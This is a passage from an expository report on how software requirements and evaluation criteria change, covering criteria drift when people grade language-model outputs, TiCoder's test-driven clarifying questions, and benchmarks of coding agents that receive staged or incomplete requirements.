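One of their reasons is that the available technology may not be able to meet the specification. For example, a specification may describe a stack, a store from which a program removes the most recently added item first, without limiting how many items it can hold. If the programmer uses a fixed-size array, the stack can fill up. Somebody then has to add a limit to the specification and decide what happens when the program reaches it.

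Their other reason is that programmers can discover features worth adding while they implement a specification. The programmer of a text editor might build its search command from an existing routine that also accepts wild cards, symbols that stand for any characters. The specification required only a search for exact words, but supporting wild cards now takes little extra work, and users may want them.

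The stack example is the weaker of the two. A critic could say that the original specification was careless, since every computer has finite memory. The search example is harder to dismiss, because whether the extra feature is worth having depends on how much work it adds, and the designers learned that by choosing how to build the command.

Users learn from early versions too. Barry Boehm used the abbreviation IKIWISI, "I'll know it when I see it", for what users say when analysts ask for their requirements. As Polanyi observed of recognition in general, they can recognise things they cannot describe. A user who sees a first version may be recognising an old wish or forming a new one, and people who grade a series of results sometimes change their criteria as they go.

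### Were the late changes mistakes?

The opposing view is that most late changes correct errors that better analysis would have caught. Several cases support it. The art historian's picture archives were already on paper when the analyst asked about file formats, and DNV's surveyors already had only short breaks on board before anyone designed their app. A single faulty sensor was already a hazard before the Boeing 737 MAX flew. In each case, the people writing the specification had missed a fact, and the requirement itself had not changed.

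Berry and Wing (1984) offer a related explanation of why prototypes help. They observe that people have produced good software both by specifying it first and by building a prototype first. In both methods, the final implementation is the second time anyone has thought carefully about the problem, and Berry and Wing suggest that this may matter more than anything else about the methods. If they are right, a careful specification might reveal many of the requirements that seem to emerge only when people see a product.

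That explanation works best for facts that already exist. Nobody could have observed how patients would use the clinic's online bookings before the clinic had any. A good analyst might have predicted it from other clinics' experience, but a prediction is less certain than an observation, and someone would have had to decide whether to pay for precautions against a problem that might not occur.

Each cause of a changed requirement calls for a different remedy, so it matters whether the cause was an error. The clinic could illustrate all four causes.

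| Cause | What happens at the clinic | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Receptionists had always given deaf patients longer appointments, but had never mentioned it | Watching the receptionists |
| Error | The clinic asked for 15-minute appointments and the analyst wrote 10 | Reading the specification back to the clinic |
| Changed environment | Patients book appointments they may not need | A trial, or experience from elsewhere |
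| Changed wishes | Patients who now track parcels on their phones want to track the queue as well | Nothing at the start; a design that is cheap to change |

Lehman's postponed features do not fit any of these rows. The developers knew about them and left them out, so neither a better interview nor a better forecast would have made a difference.

### What field studies have counted

Many studies measure how real software changes, but most measure changes in the code rather than in what people want from it. Neamtiu and colleagues cite estimates that maintaining and extending programs takes 50% to 90% of their total cost. The programs in their own sample averaged about six and a half releases a year. A release may fix a fault, speed up the program or add a function, and only some of these follow from a change in what people want.

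The table compares their study with four others that they or Herraiz and colleagues describe.

| Sample | Period | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Financial software of about 3,800 modules | More than 20 years | Over 25,000 individual changes, sorted by type |
| Nine projects, including operating systems | 3 to 9 years each | Number of modules, modules changed and requests for modification |
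| Seven open-source programs in the language C | 4 to 9 years each | Changes to the declared inputs and outputs of functions |
| 8,621 SourceForge projects | The projects' recorded histories | Size in lines of code |
| Nine open-source programs (Neamtiu and colleagues) | 108 years combined | Growth, defects and changes to functions, types and variables |

None of these figures measures how often requirements change. The requests for modification come closest, but a request may be only for a repair. The other figures cannot be converted into a rate of requirements change, because a single new requirement may affect one line of code or fifty files.

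Researchers who counted requirements directly would still have to choose how to define the rate of change. Suppose a project begins with 100 requirements and, over a year, adds 20, drops 5 and rewrites 15 of the original ones. The list has grown by 15%, but 20% of the original requirements were dropped or rewritten, and the total of 40 changes is 40% of the original count. Three studies could report these three figures for the same project, and a fourth could get a different one by starting its count after the customer had signed the specification. Rates are comparable only if the studies use the same formula, the same starting point and the same rule for what counts as one requirement.

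Sorting changes by cause is harder still. The study of financial software used the common categories of corrective changes (repairing faults), adaptive changes (responding to new surroundings) and perfective changes (making improvements). Longer appointments for deaf patients and a live view of the queue would probably both count as perfective, although the first meets a need that existed from the start and was discovered later, while the second meets a new wish. Someone reading the code years later could not tell the difference. Researchers would have to record the reason for each change when somebody requests it, and ask whether it would have been a good idea when the project began. Without such records, the claim that most late changes are errors remains plausible for some projects but unproven in general.

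### The old theorem

A proof that a program meets its specification remains valid, but it does not show whether the program will have to change. Lehman and Ramil note that once the specification is fixed, accepting an S-type program requires no further assumptions, but that the program may later need work because of an oversight, a new purpose or a change in its surroundings.

In the notation of the zoo turnstile example, W, S ⊢ R remains valid whatever happens at the zoo. If a domain assumption in W becomes false, engineers can no longer use the deduction to determine whether R holds. If people replace R with a new requirement, the deduction may still apply to the world, but its conclusion is one that nobody needs. Engineers then have to write a new specification, derive the new requirement from it and prove the program correct again. They can keep any part of the old proof unaffected by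 the change. For example, the clinic will always want a guarantee that no two patients have the same appointment with the same doctor.

The boundaries between parts of a program seem to be more stable than their contents. Neamtiu and colleagues found that developers changed the body of a function between 15.5 and 30.3 times as often as its signature, which declares its kinds of input and output. This stability would help only a little with reusing a proof. A booking function that takes a patient and returns an appointment keeps the same signature even if the clinic changes which appointment the patient should get. The programs studied were also mature, and signatures change more often in young ones.

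Sometimes the old theorem becomes evidence against the program. Suppose that in 1982 somebody had verified a mail program against this condition:

for every message m: WellFormed(m) and RecipientExists(m) → Delivered(m)

A modern user wants the program to refuse forgeries:

for every message m: Forged(m) → not Delivered(m)

The program was proved to deliver every well-formed message addressed to a real person, which includes some forged messages. Now that a new requirement forbids delivering forged messages, the same proof shows that the program violates it.

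## Criteria that form while people judge results

People used email for years before they required it to be protected against forgery. Criteria can also change within an hour, while one person grades a stack of results and the rest of the task stays the same. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues named this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). It is a problem when a person serves as the oracle, because that person may judge the same result differently after seeing twenty more.

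### Nine practitioners and 100 tweets

Shankar and colleagues built EvalGen, a tool for checking a language model's outputs automatically. It suggests criteria in English and writes several candidate checks for each one, as Python code or as instructions to another language model. Meanwhile, the user marks outputs as good or bad, and the tool selects the checks that agree best with those marks.

Nine people experienced in building products on language models tried the tool on 100 outputs. GPT-3.5 Turbo had produced each output by listing up to three well-known people or other entities from a tweet, with instructions not to extract hashtags. Seven participants began with criteria. Six of them asked the tool for suggestions, and one wrote a criterion first. The other two graded five to ten outputs before choosing criteria, and one of them said grading had revealed rules missing from the instructions.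 One of the seven who began with criteria later said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

Five of the nine drifted in two ways. They wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them started with this criterion:

for every entity e in the output: ProperNoun(e)

Two people judging the outputs at first rejected any that listed an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing that the number of proper nouns varied between outputs, both wanted to require only that *most* of the entities be proper nouns. An output listing "Nike", "Serena Williams" and "shoes" would fail the first rule and pass the second.

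An existing proof can remain useful when the author relaxes a criterion. A program proved to list only proper nouns also meets the relaxed criterion, as long as it lists something, even though the old specification was unsound by the author's new standard. If the author adds a criterion instead, somebody has to prove that the program meets it.

Participants also interpreted the same criterion differently while grading. When a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant did not want Nike in the output at all, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. The tool gave both the same check, which looked for the # character and matched only the second participant's grades.

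Shankar and colleagues describe a circular process in which people need criteria to grade outputs but work out those criteria by grading. People can start with a rough criterion, revise it and grade again. However, their early grades then rest on criteria they later abandon, which is also a problem for software that asks a user questions and treats every answer as permanent. Several participants wanted to change their earlier grades. One twice marked an output as bad, without believing that it was, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

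Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria before judging outputs. That is too strong as a general claim, since people know what a sorted list is before they see one. The researchers also doubt that more time would have settled the participants' criteria, but the study could not test this because each person had at most 40 minutes with the tool.

### Discovery, construction or adaptation

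Somebody might relax "all" to "most" for at least three reasons. They may have realized that they never objected to one stray word and had stated the rule too strictly. They may have had no view about stray words until they had to judge an output that contained one. Or they may have lowered the standard because so many of the model's outputs failed it.

Psychologists have evidence from gambling that people construct some preferences on the spot. Suppose one bet offers a 90% chance of winning $10 and another a 10% chance of winning $90, so that each is worth $9 on average. Many people choose the first bet when offered both, yet demand a higher price to sell the second. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported these reversals in 1971 and later found them among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. If people looked up a stored value for each bet, choosing and pricing would put the bets in the same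 order. Instead, people seem to focus on the chance of winning when they choose and on the amount when they set a price. Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often work out what they prefer only when somebody asks, so the form of the question affects the answer.

The explanations predict different things about grading.

| Explanation | What should happen as people see more outputs | What should change their criteria |
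|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The criteria settle, and different outputs lead the same person to the same ones | Cases that reveal a badly worded or missing rule |
| Construction | The criteria may settle, but could have settled elsewhere | The form of the question, such as scoring outputs singly or comparing two |
| Adaptation | The criteria move again whenever the outputs change | The quality and features of the outputs that people happen to see |

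Researchers could distinguish discovery from adaptation by showing one group outputs from a weak model and another group outputs from a strong one, then asking both to grade the same third batch. The groups should end up with similar criteria if people are discovering a standard, but the group that saw weak outputs should be more lenient if people are adapting. Researchers could also vary the form of the question to detect construction.

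In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) collected people's criteria before and after they saw model outputs. In 2024 they recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users who had received help from such professionals. For each of three requests, such as one for advice on losing weight, participants first wrote criteria from the request alone, then read three models' answers and revised or added to their list.

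All the groups produced about as many new or revised criteria after reading the answers as they had written beforehand. The dietitians had written no criteria about formatting or ease of understanding in advance. Afterwards they wrote an average of 1.4 about formatting and 4.2 about ease of understanding.

Some added criteria look like discoveries of views people already held. After an answer recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, one dietitian ruled them out, and presumably had a low opinion of both already. Other criteria look more like adaptations to the answers people saw. After one answer began by saying whether a breakfast cereal was a good choice, a dietitian wrote a criterion requiring that. Experts, lay users and language models all began to write criteria describing features of the answers in front of them. Szymanski and colleagues therefore ask how much of the change is real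 drift and how much is overfitting, which in machine learning means fitting particular examples so closely that the result does not carry over to new ones.

The convergence does not settle the question, because people who see the same good idea may all recognise it as something they wanted. Everyone who judged a given request read the same three answers, so the study could not show whether different answers would have produced different criteria. The study also had no group that spent the extra time thinking without reading any answers.

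The explanations lead to opposite advice. If grading reveals a standard that people already have, they should look at examples before writing any criteria. If examples pull people away from their standard, experts should write their criteria first, as Szymanski and colleagues recommend. A team can do both by keeping its first list of criteria and recording the output that prompted each change. It can then ask whether the change would still make sense if that output had never appeared.

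### Letting people revise their criteria

Several newer tools let people edit their criteria. iRULER helps people write a rubric, which is a table of criteria with a description of each level of quality, and then use it to revise a text. Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *iRULER*, asked 36 people to write rubrics from scratch. The tool scored each draft against a "rubric of rubrics", explained the score and suggested improvements. Rubrics written with this help averaged 86.3 out of 100, compared with 79.7 for people who saw scores for each criterion without explanations and 78.4 for people who received only an overall score and general comments. The scores came from a language model and measured how well made each rubric was, not whether it expressed what its author wanted.

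Only six other people completed the whole cycle of writing a rubric, applying it to a text and revising it. They went back an average of 1.9 times before they were satisfied, and their rubrics gained 7.5 points. One noticed that the "organization" criterion was also measuring grammar, and narrowed it to structure. Another described their brain as "splitting in two" when they had to judge the rubric and the essay at once. These results show that people use the chance to revise, but there was no comparison group, and being satisfied at the end of a 45-minute session does not mean that the criteria have settled.

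Attune, a tool presented in *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026), derives criteria from the material being judged. A language model compares pairs of records, such as two student essays, and gives reasons for preferring one. The tool turns these reasons into a list of criteria and assigns scores that contradict as few of the comparisons as possible. The researchers designed it after watching 12 practitioners discover criteria bit by bit while looking at a model's scores. They then observed eight experts in medicine, law, education and AI evaluation using it for 35 to 40 minutes each.

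Five of the experts added one or two criteria, and five deleted between one and three. An emergency surgeon added age because losing blood is more dangerous for a child. After this first inspection the experts rarely returned to the list, which seems to be evidence that criteria don't keep changing indefinitely, though they may have accepted a plausible list because it was already there. But their priorities were still changing, and they spent much of the remaining time adjusting how the criteria combined into scores. One told the tool to give less weight to the number of relevant examples in an essay and more to persuasive reasoning.

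Chopra and colleagues also tested how well Attune follows feedback. Given one correctly scored example for each possible score, Attune matched clinicians' ratings of simulated emergency patients 63% of the time, compared with 46% for a method that used the same examples to improve a written prompt. With written scoring rules, Attune matched the ratings 86% of the time and the other method 78%. The correct scores were fixed in advance, so these tests do not show whether Attune could keep up with a user's changing standard.

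*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a language model, rather than a person, revises the criteria. The model reads reviewers' comments on particular passages, infers a rubric, and uses it to predict comments on other passages. It then compares its predictions with the real comments and revises the rubric, for ten rounds. Another model call scored the predictions out of ten. Across nine tasks, the average score was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first rubric and 4.93 after refinement.

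Most of that gain came from tasks where the criteria were already easy to write down. For seven of the nine tasks, Yoshida and colleagues had a model generate the comments from an existing rubric. The score rose from 1.18 to 7.43 in the cybersecurity task, but only from 3.00 to 3.42 for one reviewer's real comments on research proposals. The method also assumes that the comments all reflect one stable set of criteria. If the reviewer's standard had shifted between the first proposal and the last, the rubric would mix the earlier and later standards.

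### Do experts recognise quality?

All these tools require people to recognise a good result, even if they cannot say what makes it good. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how far experienced researchers agree about proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers judged each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

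Baig and colleagues compared one researcher's preference between two proposals with the scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. Guessing would produce agreement half the time.

| Preferences checked | Comparisons | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 370 | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 353 | 49% |
| Only those held with strong confidence, after discussion | 65 | 68% |
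| The final benchmark, which also required a gap of at least two points | 85 | 77% |

Suppose that each pair of proposals has a better member, and that two researchers each identify it with probability *p*, independently of one another. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability of agreement is

p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 68% then corresponds to a *p* of 0.8, and agreement of 53% to a *p* of about 0.62. On these assumptions, a typical first judgment is only a little better than a coin toss. The assumptions may be wrong, since researchers can make the same mistake, and in some pairs neither option may be better.

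The 77% estimate is for 92 pairs of proposals that Baig and colleagues selected because one researcher strongly and clearly preferred one proposal. They could check 85 of these pairs, often by combining scores from two different people. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. Experts can therefore recognise large differences in quality fairly reliably, but these figures do not apply to proposals in general.

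Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread a proposal. The researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or about six minutes each. A reader of *TASTE* objected on the forum LessWrong that this kind of exercise doesn't give judges the resources to form a considered opinion. That is a fair explanation for some of the disagreement, although people who grade results for an AI developer may have no more time.

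Language models did worse. The best, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the benchmark's labels. The others scored close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. The benchmark has so few pairs that each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so small differences between models mean little. Models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though their instructions told them not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs that shared one.

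An institution's past decisions may contain a more consistent standard than its individual experts can apply. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, trained language models on journals' publication decisions. These models judged research pitches in management better than human experts or frontier models without this training, which barely exceeded chance. This method treats the journals' decisions as correct, so a model trained this way would also learn the journals' prejudices.

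Agreement matters less when somebody can measure the result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight fixed research problems, each with a score, and compared how much computing the models and human experts needed for their experiments to reach the same score. By this measure, the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The scores showed which experiments worked, so nobody had to agree on which ones looked promising, though somebody had already chosen the problems and decided how to score them.

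## Refining a specification by asking the user questions

People who cannot write down a criterion can often still judge a single result. If their criterion stays the same while they judge, a computer can choose results to show them and infer the criterion from their judgments. In *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*, Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues (2022) introduced TiCoder, a tool that does this for short programs. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) later tried it with programmers in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*.

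### TiCoder step by step

The user describes a function in English, and the tool then works as follows.

1. A language model writes many candidate programs. It also writes tests, each of which pairs an input with a proposed output.
2. The tool runs every program on every test.
3. It picks the test that divides the programs most evenly and asks the user whether the proposed output is right.
4. It discards the programs that disagree with the answer.
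5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until it reaches a set number of questions or has no tests left. The user receives the remaining programs and the tests they approved.

To measure how evenly a test divides the programs, the tool counts those that pass and those that fail, then divides the smaller number by the larger. An even split scores 1, and a test on which all the programs agree scores 0. If the split is even, either answer from the user removes half the programs.

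Lahiri illustrates the method with the request "Find the shared elements from two lists" and two tests. Suppose the model has written these four programs, which were made up for this report.

| Program | Result for [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] | Result for [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] |
|---|---|---|
| A: each shared value once | [2,3] | [2] |
| B: everything in the first list that is also in the second | [2,3] | [2,2] |
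| C: as many copies of a value as both lists contain | [2,3] | [2,2] |
| D: values in the same position in both lists | [] | [2] |

In one of Lahiri's tests, the proposed output for the first pair of lists is [2,3]. Three programs pass and one fails, so the test scores 1/3. In the other test, the proposed output for the second pair is [2,2]. This test scores 1, so the tool asks about it first. The user wants each value only once and says no, which removes B and C. Of the two programs left, only A passes the first test, so A is the only one that remains when the user says yes to [2,3].

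If the user had approved [2,2], B and C would have remained, and neither test could have distinguished them. The tool would have needed another input, such as the pair [2,2] and [2], for which B returns [2,2] and C returns [2].

Rejecting [2,2] rules out only that output. Lahiri's conclusion that the user wants no repeats also depends on which programs the model wrote. In a second version of TiCoder, the user supplies the right output instead. In this example the user would supply [2], which would eliminate every program that returns anything else.

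### Fifteen programmers and five programs

Fakhoury and colleagues gave 15 programmers three small tasks. In one, a function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list of whole numbers, counting from 0. For each task, the programmers had to pick the one correct program out of five. Each programmer did one task with no questions and one with each of the two versions of TiCoder.

| | No questions | Judging a proposed output | Supplying the output |
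|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental load, out of 100 | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The increase from 40% to 84% was statistically significant. The increase to 64% and the differences in time were not.

The missing-number task shows why asking users to supply an output is riskier than asking them to confirm one. When the tool proposed 0 as the answer for [1,2,4,6], every participant who saw the question agreed, correctly. When participants had to fill in the answer themselves, half wrongly wrote 3. After a mistake like this, the tool discards every correct program.

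These results come from only 15 judgments per version. The researchers chose the programs and two tests for each task in advance, and made sure the tests would eliminate one or two faulty programs. Participants who answered correctly therefore had fewer programs left to choose from, which would have made the task easier in any case. Lahiri calls the participants professional developers, but the study lists six from industry and nine from academia.

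The participants also didn't need these programs themselves. The researchers told them what each function should do and answered their questions about it. The study is good evidence that tests help people judge code against an intention someone has explained to them, but it did not measure whether tests help people discover what they want.

To test TiCoder on more tasks, Fakhoury and colleagues used a correct reference program to answer its questions in place of a user. On 427 short Python problems, GPT-4-32k's top-ranked program was correct 67% of the time without questions, 82% after one question and 84% after five. Real users would probably gain less, since they sometimes answer incorrectly.

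### Learners, teachers and verifiers

Computer scientists studied this kind of dialogue long before language models. In 1987 Dana Angluin described a learner that identifies an unknown set of strings by asking a teacher two types of question. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a particular string belongs to the set. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a description of the whole set, and if the description is wrong, the teacher must give a string that the description misclassifies.

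Counterexample-guided synthesis uses a similar exchange to write programs. Suppose the goal is a function that returns the larger of two numbers, and the first example is that 5 and 3 give 5. The synthesiser may propose "return the first number". A verifier checks this against the formal specification and finds that it fails for 2 and 7. The synthesiser adds that case to its examples and tries again. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, describe such methods as conversations between a learner and an oracle, which is sometimes a person, and assume that the oracle always answers correctly.

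TiCoder's questions resemble membership queries. A user can say whether [2,2] is the right output for two short lists, but usually cannot say whether a program is right for every pair of lists. In counterexample-guided synthesis, a verifier can answer that second question, but only because somebody has already written the specification. TiCoder has no such verifier, so it may narrow the candidates to a single program that is still wrong. The tests it has collected are a sound specification if the user answered correctly, but they cover only a few inputs.

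### Clarifying questions by language models

A language model can also ask open questions, such as how a program should break ties. The user's answer may include something that none of the model's candidate programs allowed for. According to *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), most real sessions with coding agents begin with brief, incomplete or vague instructions. Even a short request can be ambiguous. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Output the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B.

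Researchers usually test clarifying questions by hiding some of a task's requirements and simulating a user who reveals them when asked. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, did this with bug reports and found that interaction improved performance by up to 74%. Three studies from 2026 also measured how well models did when they had all the requirements from the start:

- Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, used 100 tasks based on real commissions from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000.
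- Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, removed details from bug reports. One model asked the questions and another wrote the repair.
- Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, designed tasks in which most gaps become apparent only after work has begun.

| Study | Model asking | No questions | With questions | All requirements given |
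|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| Li and colleagues | GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues | GPT-5 | 22% | 36% | 42% |
| Trinh and colleagues, database queries | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5% or less | 39% | 91% |
| Trinh and colleagues, software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5% or less | 9% | 69% |

Asking questions recovered between half and 70% of the lost performance in the first three rows. The shortfall is larger in the last two rows, partly because a model could pass those tasks only by filling every gap in the specification. Newer models do better on the Upwork tasks, where GPT-6 Astra completed 67 of the 100 after asking its own questions.

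Models often ask too few questions. The problems in ClarifyCodeBench were missing 1.65 details on average, but GPT-5 asked only 0.70 questions per problem and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29. Letting Claude reason for longer did not make it ask more. When two details were missing, no model asked about both more than 8% of the time. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, but the nine newer models that Li and colleagues tested also stopped early. On average, they ended the conversation when the client had fully disclosed only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements.

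Models notice some omissions more easily than others. In the tests by Fang and colleagues, three of five models asked about missing units in two-thirds of cases, but each of the five asked about a missing rule for comparing items in at most one-eighth of cases.

Asking more questions is not always better, because users may be unable to answer them. In the study by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, GPT-5 asked about five questions per bug report, but only 37% of them were about information in the complete report. The researchers trained a much smaller model to ask about useful details that a user was likely to know. This model asked three questions per report and achieved slightly better results than GPT-5. When they trained the model without a reward for answerable questions, the results were hardly better than with no questions.

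Results from two studies support having a model look around first, then ask questions, then build. Trinh and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. In Li and colleagues' study, models could inspect the supplied files before asking anything, and asking before coding worked much better than mixing questions with coding. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 49% of the tasks the first way and 26% the second. Li and colleagues suggest that a model that asks while coding may confuse its earlier assumptions with the current requirements.

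### How many questions are needed

Suppose there are N candidate meanings, one of which is right, and the user answers yes or no without error. A series of k answers can take at most 2ᵏ different forms, and each candidate needs a different one. So the number of questions needed in the worst case is at least

k ≥ log₂ N

If each yes-or-no question halves the remaining candidates, six questions are enough to identify one of 64 candidates, and 20 are enough for a million. If each question can single out only one candidate, the user may have to answer 63 questions to identify one of 64. Open questions can be more efficient, because an answer with more than two possible values can rule out more candidates at once.

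Now suppose that one answer in ten is wrong, at random. The chance that six answers are all correct is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Each answer also carries less information. If p is the probability of a wrong answer, the information in bits is at most

I(p) = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A reliable answer to a yes-or-no question gives 1 bit of information. If each answer has a 0.1 probability of being wrong, it gives only 0.531 bits, so identifying one of 64 candidates, which requires 6 bits, takes about 6 / 0.531 = 11.3 answers. At an error probability of 0.2 it takes about 22, and at 0.5 the answers give no information.

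*Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves that for large numbers of candidates, no method of searching an ordered list can do much better than this on average. Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy searching*, describe methods that come close. Their methods weight each candidate and adjust the weights after every answer instead of discarding candidates, so a single mistake does not eliminate the right candidate. Greater confidence takes more questions. For a type of search in which each answer points towards the target, one of their formulas puts the average at about 21 questions at most for 64 candidates and 95% confidence.

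The calculation assumes that errors are independent. The participants who wrote 3 for the missing number had probably overlooked the instruction to start from 0. They might well have given the same wrong answer if the tool had repeated the question.

### When the assumptions fail

**The intended meaning is not among the candidates.** In the tests with a simulated user, none of GPT-4-32k's 100 programs was right for about 13% of the problems, so no series of questions could have found a correct one. If the user's answers eliminate every program, the user at least learns that none was right. But the programs may all share a mistake. For example, all four programs for shared elements treat "Ann" and "ann" as different values. A test with these names would score 0 because every program gives the same result, so the tool would rank it last and might never ask the user about it.

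**The user may not know the answer.** Fakhoury and colleagues give the example of being asked for the hundredth prime number. They consider it essential that users can skip a question, because a guess may eliminate the right program. Skipping avoids that risk but doesn't eliminate any candidate programs. TiCoder also lets users answer "undefined" when the function is not meant to handle an input. In one case its highest-scoring test used an empty list, for which the reference program crashed, so the simulated user's answer eliminated nothing. Such an answer could still be useful in a specification, as a precondition that the list must not be empty.

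**The user answers "it depends".** Suppose a shop wants each shared value once when it compares mailing lists, but every copy when it compares stock. Then neither yes nor no is the right answer to the question about [2,2]. The function needs a third input for the purpose of the comparison, which all four programs lack. An open question might reveal this, but the model would then have to write new programs.

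**Two users may want different things.** A warehouse manager may want the stock report to list every copy, while an accountant wants each item once. If the tool applies both users' answers about [2,2], it eliminates all four programs. If it asks only one user, it returns a program that the other would reject, and nobody learns of the disagreement. A method designed for random errors would treat one person's answers as mistakes. Trinh and colleagues include contradictory instructions in their tasks, but each contradiction has a single correct resolution, which the simulated user knows. A disagreement between real colleagues may have no correct resolution until somebody with authority chooses one.

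### An editor who changes the limit

The calculation also assumes that the intended meaning is fixed before the first question. Suppose a publisher wants software to accept typed pages with up to a certain number of errors, and the limit is between 0 and 7. Three reliable answers should be enough to identify the limit among these eight candidates. The editor starts with a limit of 2, but after two questions raises it to 5, having noticed that most of the errors are misplaced commas.

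| Question | Editor's limit at the time | Answer | Limits still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a page with 4 errors acceptable? | 2 | No | 0 to 3 |
| Is a page with 2 errors acceptable? | 2 | Yes | 2 or 3 |
| Is a page with 3 errors acceptable? | 5 | Yes | 3 |

The software infers a limit of 3, which the editor has never wanted. Every answer was honest and correct when the editor gave it, and the answers are consistent with one another, so they give no sign of a problem. A program that enforced this limit would reject pages that the editor would now accept.

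Repeating the first question would reveal the change, because the editor would now accept four errors. But the software could not tell whether the editor had changed the limit or made a mistake, because a limit of 3 conflicts with one of the four answers, and so does every limit from 4 to 7. Trusting the latest answer would be right if the limit had changed, but it would also let a careless reply replace a correct one. The simplest remedy is to show the editor both answers and ask which still applies.

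The benchmarks do not test whether a model can cope with the criteria drift that Shankar and colleagues observed. Li and colleagues keep the requirements fixed throughout each task, and *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* (2026) instructs its simulated user not to contradict or revoke anything it has already said.

### Which gaps questions can close

Questions work best when the system has identified the alternatives and the user already has a stable preference that they can recognise in an example. A few answers can then settle points such as whether to keep repeated values, which units to use and how to break ties, although models still miss many of these gaps. Open questions can also bring out facts the system had not identified, if the user knows them and can put them into words.

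In other cases, the answers reveal a problem but do not solve it. If the user rejects every candidate, the system needs a new one, but the rejections do not supply it. If a manager and an accountant give conflicting answers, somebody must decide between them. An editor who answers the same question differently an hour later may need to see more pages before settling on a limit. More yes-or-no questions about the same candidates will not resolve any of these cases. If the system never asks the question that would reveal the problem, the user may discover it only when the software is in use.

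## Building in stages with feedback from the user

Developers can make that discovery sooner by delivering an early version. People use it and report what is wrong or missing, and the developers base the next requirement on their reports.

The idea is much older than language models. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred Brooks told software teams to plan on throwing their first system away, because they would end up doing so anyway. Barry Boehm's spiral model, from the 1980s, divided a project into cycles. In each cycle the team sets objectives, compares options, tackles the most serious risks (often by building a prototype), produces the next version and plans the following cycle. Later "agile" teams cut the cycle to a few weeks. A coding agent can produce a new version in minutes, so trying a version may now take people longer than producing it takes the agent.

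### Three ways to delegate a task

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents FeatureLoop, a set of 61 tasks that add features to existing programs. In one task, the user first asks for a menu in the drawing program Excalidraw that creates a new shape from an existing one. The user later asks for an arrow joining the two shapes, and then for the arrow to change its route when somebody drags a shape. If the arrow stays where it was after the user has asked for it to move, the user's complaint is a correction rather than a new requirement.

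Twelve models attempted every task in three ways, with 732 runs for each way. A run succeeded only if the final program met every requirement from every stage and broke nothing that had worked before the task. The table includes the average number of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

| Way of delegating | What the model received | Success | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
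| Everything at the start | The complete specification, for one session | 40.3% | 6.9 million |
| Staged requests | One request at a time, with one response to each | 51.6% | 12.1 million |
| Staged requests with correction | The same, plus up to two reports of faults at each stage | 64.1% | 17.8 million |

GPT-6 Astra did best in all three, with 59%, 69% and 72%. Grok 4.6 gained the most from correction, rising from 38% to 64%.

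Models did better when they learned the requirements later, but each new request also gave them another turn at the work. Before sending a request, the evaluator checked what the program could already do and asked only for the rest, which gave the model some information about its progress. A fairer comparison would have given a model with the complete specification the same number of turns. Without that comparison, the first gain does not show that holding requirements back is useful in itself. Staging also used more tokens per successful run, 23 million compared with 17 million.

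The second gain is easier to interpret because the staged runs differed only in whether the model could receive corrections. In 119 cases, a model succeeded at a task only when corrections were available, and in 28 cases only when they were not. Some of this was luck, since 57 of the 119 successful runs never received a correction. But luck should help both kinds of run, and the net gain of about 12 percentage points is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it.

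### Repairs that failed and features that broke

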